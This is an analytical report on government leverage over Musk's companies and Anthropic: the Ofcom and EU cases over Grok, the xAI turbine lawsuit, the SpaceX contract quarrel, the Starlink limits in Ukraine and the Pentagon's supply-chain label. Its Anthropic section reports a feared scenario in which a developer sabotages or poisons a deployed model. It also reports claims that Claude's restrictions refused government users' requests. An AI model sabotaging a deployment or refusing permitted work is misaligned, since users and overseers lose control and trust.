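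In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some unverified accounts could still reach pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the fix as a new restriction on Grok, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that started the case.

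Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X by then. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A block is less likely, because it would require the breach to be ongoing. In October Ofcom's online safety director proposed closing this gap with orders against services that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, as well as a power to demand urgent interim action (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). The current rules do at least give a company a reason to fix a problem late, since it can avoid a block by doing so.

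#### The European Union

The Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the law it used to impose the €120 million fine. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on the platform, including illegal content and violence against women. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk report before launching the Grok features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

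X looks vulnerable here. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service from the platform that the Act regulates. Vergnolle rejects this argument because she considers Grok either part of X or closely connected to it. She warns that accepting the argument would let platforms leave any risky feature out of their reports.

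The Commission had still not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. That week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban when it was not yet enforcing its existing rules. But the ban has the advantage of applying to the AI tool itself, so it could cover images that never appear on a platform.

#### California

On 16 January California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. The California attorney general's office said in early February that its investigation was "still very much underway", and no result had been reported by early December. Private lawsuits continued, and they included accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

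### The gas turbines in Southaven

xAI needs far more electricity for its AI chips than most local grids can supply quickly. At Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, it installed dozens of natural gas turbines to power a $20 billion data centre. Turbines of this kind emit pollutants that form smog, and US law generally requires the operator of a large source of pollution to get an air permit.

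Requiring a permit for a data centre's turbines gives a state unusual power over an AI developer. Musk could leave Brazil by closing an office, but a data centre takes a long time to move, and its chips cannot train or run a model without electricity. If a court orders the electricity turned off, the owner cannot just pay a fine and carry on. Officials have to enforce the requirement, though, and if an owner starts the turbines before getting a permit, they must decide whether to shut down a plant that is already running.

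#### The arguments over the permit

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, and other groups sued xAI. They argue that it broke the federal Clean Air Act by running the turbines without a required permit, and that it endangered the health of nearby families. Cook and Chan reported that the plant is close to homes, schools and churches.

xAI has argued that turbines of this kind are temporary and therefore exempt. Mississippi's environmental regulator took a similar view, treating the trailer-mounted machines as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The weakness of this argument is that dozens of turbines running together can pollute as much as a permanent power plant, whether or not they have wheels. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also declined to exempt turbines just because they were portable or temporary. Since xAI disputes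 that it needed a permit at all, this is a legal disagreement and not open defiance.

#### The Justice Department's intervention

In mid-June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Cook and Chan dated the motion to July, but WGAU's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) reported it on 16 June.

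The department argues that the Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen's suit, and that this right includes ending the suit. It also argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch authority over enforcing federal law, so private citizens cannot continue a case that the executive branch opposes. It cites national security as well, because the US military uses Grok.

The obvious difficulty with the first argument is that Congress wrote an explicit power of dismissal into the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud, but not into the Clean Air Act. Under the Clean Air Act, the government can stop a citizen's suit by itself enforcing the law against the polluter, but here the department wants to end the suit without doing so. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, an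 environmental law group that represents the plaintiffs, called citizen suits an essential backstop for when regulators fail.

In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Days later, on 23 October, the Justice Department filed a complaint against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the department's objection. The filing was partly a formality, since the judge had told the EPA to file a pleading, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) noted, though Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) presented it as a new attack on the plaintiffs. But the department is seeking much the same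 result that the judge had just refused, and may be preparing an appeal.

If the department wins, private citizens could enforce the Clean Air Act against an AI developer only with the permission of the administration, which may be one of the developer's customers. Mississippi could still act under its own law, but its regulator had accepted the turbines as temporary. As of late October, the court had not decided whether xAI broke the Act.

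## SpaceX and the United States government

In June 2025, a year before his Justice Department went to court on xAI's side, President Donald Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Neither man carried out his threat. The United States is SpaceX's home state, but it also buys launches, crew flights and military communications from the company, and no competitor could take over most of that work quickly.

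### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk left his post as a government adviser on 30 May with a warm send-off in the Oval Office. Less than a week later, he and Trump were publicly fighting over the president's tax and spending bill, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*.

On 5 June, Trump criticised Musk in the Oval Office, and Musk answered with a series of posts on X. Trump then wrote on Truth Social that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's "Governmental Subsidies and Contracts", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Within hours, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. A few hours later, an X user suggested that both men cool off for a couple of days. "Good advice. Ok, we won't decommission Dragon," Musk replied, according to a Reuters account in The Express Tribune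 (2025).

Trump did not withdraw his threat that evening. Four people told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that the White House had instructed the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, so that it could retaliate if it chose to. Pentagon officials were also considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a new missile defence system.

The Wall Street Journal instead described the review as a search for waste. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" giving each contract's value and the competitors who could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The request came four days after the quarrel, which makes Reuters' account more plausible, though the official may have wanted to find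 waste. Officials concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* reported that a few might face more scrutiny and that the government had cancelled none.

These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the government does not seem to have published the scorecards. The law may also have discouraged cancellation. Legal experts told Bloomberg (2025) that Trump could not simply revoke the contracts himself, because he would have to follow contracting procedures and would probably face lawsuits.

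### What each side would lose

The US government supplied 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, down from 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), so the government paid it about $3.9 billion. SpaceX restated its past accounts to include X and xAI, so the rocket and satellite business alone probably got more than a fifth of its revenue from the government.

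| What one side needs from the other | In 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's federal contracts | About $22 billion in June | At least $10 billion in new contracts since May 2025 |
| SpaceX's share of US launches to orbit | Nearly 94% | Roughly 90% in 2026, to mid-November |
| Crew flights to the space station | Dragon was the only working US craft | NASA ordered three more Dragon flights for $946 million in September 2026 |
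| Starlink on a US attack drone | No figure reported | About $25,000 a month per terminal, up from $5,000 |

*SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) provides the figures for new contracts and launch shares, and takes the contract total from the left-leaning Democracy Defenders Fund. The launch shares overstate the government's dependence because they include the many flights on which SpaceX carries its own Starlink satellites. But the government depends almost entirely on SpaceX to fly crews. Boeing's Starliner, the other craft NASA commissioned, returned from its 2024 test flight without its astronauts. Without SpaceX's Dragon capsule, NASA would have to rely on Russia to reach the International Space Station (Fortune, *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent*, 2025).

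SpaceX's need for government money is shrinking. Its AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), nearly twice what the government paid SpaceX in all of 2025. In the previous quarter, a single customer, probably Anthropic, provided 19.5% of revenue (The Next Web, 2026, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

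### Why neither threat was worth carrying out

A rough value for a threat is what the other side would lose minus what carrying it out would cost the side making it. The table applies this to the quarrel, using invented figures in billions of dollars.

| Threat | Loss to the other side | Cost to the side that acts | Worth of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cancels every SpaceX contract | 4 | 10 | −6 |
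| SpaceX retires Dragon | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Government gives one future contract to a rival | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

If the government cancelled all its SpaceX contracts, the company would lose about a year of government income, but the government would lose its crew flights and have to delay military satellites. If SpaceX retired Dragon, NASA would lose its crew flights, but SpaceX would lose the crew payments, owe damages for breach of contract and probably lose military work later. Neither side would carry out its threat, even if it valued a dollar lost by the other as much as a dollar gained for itself. Each could see this about the other, so neither had much reason to give way.

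The result changes if the owner counts only his own money. With his present stake of about 42%, Musk would bear about 2.9 of SpaceX's loss of 7, so retiring Dragon would be a net gain of 2.1 for him if he were that angry. He backed down anyway. He may have cared about SpaceX beyond his share of its profits, or worried about Tesla, whose shares fell by about 14% that day. But the example shows how a controlling owner could carry out a threat that would be ruinous for the company.

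Trump would not have paid the government's 10 himself either. But his threat went to agencies that would have had to do without the contracts and could explain the consequences. Nobody at SpaceX could make Musk wait for a similar review.

Giving a future contract to a rival is the only threat in the table with a positive value, because the government does not have to replace anything it already uses. The scorecards were in effect a way to find such contracts. But the government does not seem to have used even this threat much. SpaceX's new contracts include nearly $2.3 billion for military communication satellites and nearly $4.2 billion for a space-based tracking radar. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave Musk a role in deciding which weapons to build (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build*). Musk's reconciliation with Trump probably explains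 this better than any calculation of costs.

SpaceX can also use its position to raise prices without threatening to cut off service. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military put Starlink terminals on LUCAS drones, which dive into their targets. SpaceX argued that the military was paying for a cheaper service than it was using, according to Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*. The Pentagon objected that the $25,000 monthly fee was meant for aircraft, not for drones that stayed connected for minutes or hours. It paid anyway, almost doubling the cost of each drone from about $30,000. SpaceX may have had a fair commercial argument, but the Pentagon could hardly change supplier during a bombing campaign.

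### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but the drones had no Starlink connection near the coast. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk said that coverage near Crimea had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

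Declining to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting it off in the middle of an attack. SpaceX had good reason to avoid taking part in an attack on a nuclear power's fleet. In either version, though, Musk, rather than an elected government, made the decision.

A second episode that autumn is harder to reconcile with Musk's account of restraint. Three people told Reuters that he ordered a shutoff in parts of Ukraine on or around 30 September 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a fear that some senior US officials shared. The length of the outage is unclear. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

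In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. It also uses Starshield, a version of the network that SpaceX built for US government customers. According to Isaacson, the new arrangements let the government decide how Ukraine could use the service. On paper, this moved decisions like the one about Crimea from Musk to the government. The Pentagon kept most of the terms secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly what SpaceX gave up.

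#### The restrictions of October 2026

The arrangement did not prevent another cutoff. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals on fast-moving drones began losing their connection. SpaceX had restricted them without warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). By 15 October they worked again at up to 160 km/h, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). That was still too slow for interceptors to catch Russia's Shahed attack drones, which fly at around 180 km/h.

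Accounts of who ordered the limit conflict:

- Musk said on 14 October that the US military and "ultimately POTUS", the president, decided such limits, according to America 2.0's *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026).
- Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, which directed the Pentagon to impose the limit, as Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, reported.
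- The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that Trump had asked for it.
- On 24 October Musk said that SpaceX had throttled the service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the same day that full speeds had returned.
- A US government source told The Economist that the cutoff had bypassed the Pentagon and that there was no presidential order, according to a blogger's summary, Medoyid_ua (2026), in *The October Starshield cutoff in Ukraine bypassed the Pentagon*.

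Musk's admission shows that SpaceX imposed the limit, but not whether anyone asked it to. The Reuters and Economist accounts cannot both be right about the Pentagon's role. If the blogger's summary is accurate, the contract gave the Pentagon some power, because SpaceX partly restored service after the Pentagon warned that the company was in breach. But SpaceX still controlled the network, so it could act first and argue about the contract afterwards. By late November the limits were reportedly back. *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026), published by the little-known outlet YAC News, also counted two losses of service since October.

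Ukraine could do very little about this. It could not threaten Starlink's licence as Brazil had, because losing the service would hurt Ukraine far more than SpaceX. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported in *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* that Zelenskyy had instead asked Trump over the summer to help get permission to use Starlink against targets inside Russia.

### Rival rockets and networks

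The military had started to spread its launches among several companies before the quarrel. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 future missions among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). Two days after the exchange of threats, Warren (2025), a Democratic senator, asked Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, what he planned to do if Musk broke his contracts or Trump cancelled them.

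There has been little progress since then. In November 2026 the Pentagon signed a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company. That is 1.5% of the new contracts SpaceX had won since May 2025. Novelly reported that it will be years before the Pentagon can diversify to competitors. An industry representative told him that rival satellite networks such as Amazon Leo were still a year or two from operating. SpaceX also plans to retire its Falcon 9 rocket, which has reportedly left the Space Force unsure how to launch some future missions. Other governments have also been looking for alternatives, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025).

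The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 have promised to investigate Musk's businesses, and the investigation will probably cover the Ukrainian restrictions. Musk responded that he was "happy to cancel any" contracts the government did not want. This is easier for him to say than it was in June 2025 because AI now brings SpaceX so much other income. Shortly before the November election, Trump promised to protect him.

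### Powers the government did not use

In June 2025, Musk threatened to break a contract, and the government threatened to stop buying from his companies. This was not open defiance of an order, because Trump never gave him one. A state has stronger powers over a company on its own territory than withdrawing its business.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. Trump could have tried to use it to keep Dragon flying, though SpaceX might have argued in court that carrying astronauts was not national defence. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, urged him to use the Act to seize SpaceX, but the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Communications Act allows the president to take control of radio stations in a war or national emergency, with compensation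 for their owners. SpaceX also needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies.

Withholding the licences, like cancelling the contracts, would ground the government's own missions. An order to keep working would do the government much less harm, since the astronauts would still fly. Rubio reportedly said during the Ukrainian dispute that the government could not give orders to a private company, but the 1950 Act exists to let it do so. The quarrel therefore showed that the government could not do without SpaceX, but not whether the government could have forced the company to keep supplying it, or whether Musk's engineers would have worked as well under compulsion.

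## Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In February 2026, eight months after Trump's quarrel with Musk, the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against another supplier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

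Unlike Musk, Amodei does not control his company alone. Anthropic's board could have overruled or dismissed him, and an independent trust can appoint most of its members. The case therefore helps show which actions depend on one-person control and which any determined company might take.

### The contract and the two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

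Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

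In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Only the reliability argument would weaken as the models improved.

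On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

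Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next day, at 3:47 pm, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

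The two sides kept negotiating anyway. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, signed the memo that justified the label. On 4 March he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", and Anthropic received formal notice of the label the same day.

Anthropic refused publicly, but it did not openly defy the government as X did in Brazil. The department was asking for a contract term, which a supplier can normally turn down. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Anthropic later challenged the orders from Trump and Hegseth in court.

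### Cutting off government business

A government can usually choose what it buys, and Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Trump's order went much further, because it was permanent and covered agencies with no role in national security. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were among the agencies that acted on it within days. The agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

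Lin suspended these measures on 26 March, while the case continued. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the orders were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Her evidence included the wording of the posts, in which Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo, in which he gave its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had worked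 under the two limits for about two years without anyone calling it a risk.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no constitutional power to issue such an order. Her rulings also gave the company limited protection. Lin (2026) had written in the March order that the department did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers. An agency could therefore stop buying from Anthropic and give an ordinary commercial reason, and it would be hard to prove that the decision was retaliation.

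### The supply-chain label

A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a company as both a supplier and a subcontractor. A defence firm that has built Claude into a military system must then remove it, even if the firm is happy with Claude and its contract with Anthropic has years left.

Hegseth used two statutes, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains. They differ in wording, and companies have to challenge them in different courts.

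| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |

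Lin found that the 2010 law was aimed at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code from a hostile supplier, and did not cover a company that argued openly about its terms. She also found that officials had skipped steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the file contained only a standard sentence saying there were none. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

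His memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that any replacement had to pass the department's own tests. The government stopped relying on this argument and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. That is possible in principle, but any software supplier could try it. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the department had lost trust in it, largely because of the company's public criticism.

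#### Hegseth's ban on contractors

Neither statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The 2010 law covers only sensitive national security systems. Under his post, a firm that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to run its payroll. The government conceded that he lacked this authority and asked Lin to assume he had not meant it. She refused, because the department could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing contracts, and law firms were already advising clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

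#### The ruling for the department

The judges in Washington deferred more to the department. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

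Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that they pointed out that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation then under way. On free speech, they found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. They held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

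Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, on the ground that Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, since it is easier to fit an American company under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also read similar facts differently. Lin attributed the refusals to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of Claude's ordinary commercial version in 2025, and said that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another vendor, had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

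Katsas and Rao reasonably pointed out that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. But this is true of all large models, so their reasoning could cover every AI developer. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

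### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Governments have mostly used the act to get goods sooner. Hegseth's threat was different because Anthropic was already supplying Claude, and the dispute was over the conditions on its use.

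The rules under the Act would have given Anthropic two defences. A supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have said that its two limits were regular terms, and that it had never offered Claude without them. The department could have answered that the Act would mean little if a supplier could avoid it through its own contract terms, and that removing two clauses would not have required a new product.

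That answer works better for Claude Gov as it stood, because its limits were contractual. If the model itself had refused certain tasks, the department would have needed Anthropic's engineers to retrain it. An order to do so would raise harder questions, including whether the government can make a company produce a system that expresses views the company rejects. The engineers could also resign.

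No court has ruled on any of this, because Hegseth never used the Act. Lin treated his threat to use it as evidence against him, since he could hardly think that Anthropic was both essential to national security and likely to sabotage it. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and such a supplier may be the most worrying kind. It is harder to explain why officials who feared sabotage of the model would consider forcing the company to provide it.

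### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The department's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts enforce them. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected executives decide part of how the country defends itself. The danger is greater with a general-purpose AI model than with most equipment, because the same model may be used in many systems at once. Someone also has to decide what counts as "mass surveillance", possibly during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception.

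The department also denies that it wanted the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, it objected to a private company setting the limits, whatever they were. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

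Anthropic answers that refusing to sell is not a veto. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and the department could buy from someone else. Hegseth said it had many other vendors. Requiring only that uses be lawful also leaves some questions open, because legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. A company that knows its product's faults may also have good reason to withhold it from uses where those faults could kill someone.

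The company also objects to the punishment, arguing that if the government can treat open disagreement over a contract as a form of sabotage, any supplier that disputes terms risks losing its other customers too. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting the company, as did former military service secretaries and 149 former judges.

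The department's argument justifies ending its contract with Anthropic. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, since a contractor's own licence could otherwise bring back the two limits. It does not justify interfering with the boot maker's payroll or telling a housing finance agency to drop Claude. The department was probably right that it should not have to accept a supplier's limits, but its response probably went far beyond what was needed to avoid them, as Anthropic argued.

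It is less certain whether the department needed the label even for military systems. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasted the rarely used 2018 Act with the ordinary procurement channels the department could have used to end the relationship. The government told Lin that its ordinary powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that the normal rules for barring contractors also restrict subcontracts, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

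### What the dispute cost

Anthropic feared losing much more revenue from its other business than from its agreement with the department, which was worth at most $100 million a year. In court papers, it estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's annual ceiling.

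These were the company's own forecasts, made to persuade a judge, but some early evidence supported them. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors also raised concerns, which a controlling owner could have ignored. Amodei had more reason to listen, but Anthropic still kept both limits, so a company can publicly refuse a government without being controlled by one person.

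Anthropic avoided the worst harm. The government's lawyers cited its rising valuation and reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her March order was already protecting the company by then. The growth therefore does not show what Hegseth's ban on contractors would have done if it had stayed in force.

The change also burdened the department. In early March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That period ended at the start of September. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Claude. A day later, *DOD poised to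 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would follow within weeks. Seven months is quick for replacing software in classified systems, especially during a war. The department could do it only because it had other suppliers, whereas NASA had no other American supplier to replace SpaceX's crew flights.

Meanwhile, other officials were becoming more willing to work with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News reports at the time said that the model's users now included NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

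#### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the wording "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce those limits. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI or Amodei was right, since they would need to know what OpenAI's models refuse to do on classified networks.

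Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days before the ultimatum. xAI, the frontier developer that one person did control, therefore did not publicly dispute these terms with the department, presumably because Musk did not object to them.

Hegseth never got Anthropic to sign, but he got AI models from its competitors on the terms he wanted. The ban may also have made other developers less willing to insist on their own limits, which could matter more to the department in the long run than access to Claude.

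### The position in December 2026

Lin's final order permanently blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the label under the 2010 law, but the department can still drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The label under the 2018 Act remains in force, so the department and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's information systems. Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for their other work.

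On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

The government's appeal against Lin's March order is also unresolved. Both sides had asked the appeals court in California to wait for the ruling in Washington. If the two appeals courts disagree about whether the department punished Anthropic for its speech, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

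## Which of these measures would work on a frontier AI developer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over a contract, and other developers were ready to take the work. It would be harder for a government to get a frontier AI developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, to stop running one of its models. Many of the measures that states used on X, Telegram or Ant would be too slow for that, and a few would not affect the model.

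### Who controls the leading developers

| Developer | Person in charge | Who holds the votes | Who could remove that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Musk: more than 80%, with about 42% of the equity | Holders of the ten-vote shares, most of which he owns |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg: about 61%, with about 14% of the equity | A board that he elects |
| Google (Alphabet) | Sundar Pichai | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half between them | The board, which the two founders can replace if they agree |
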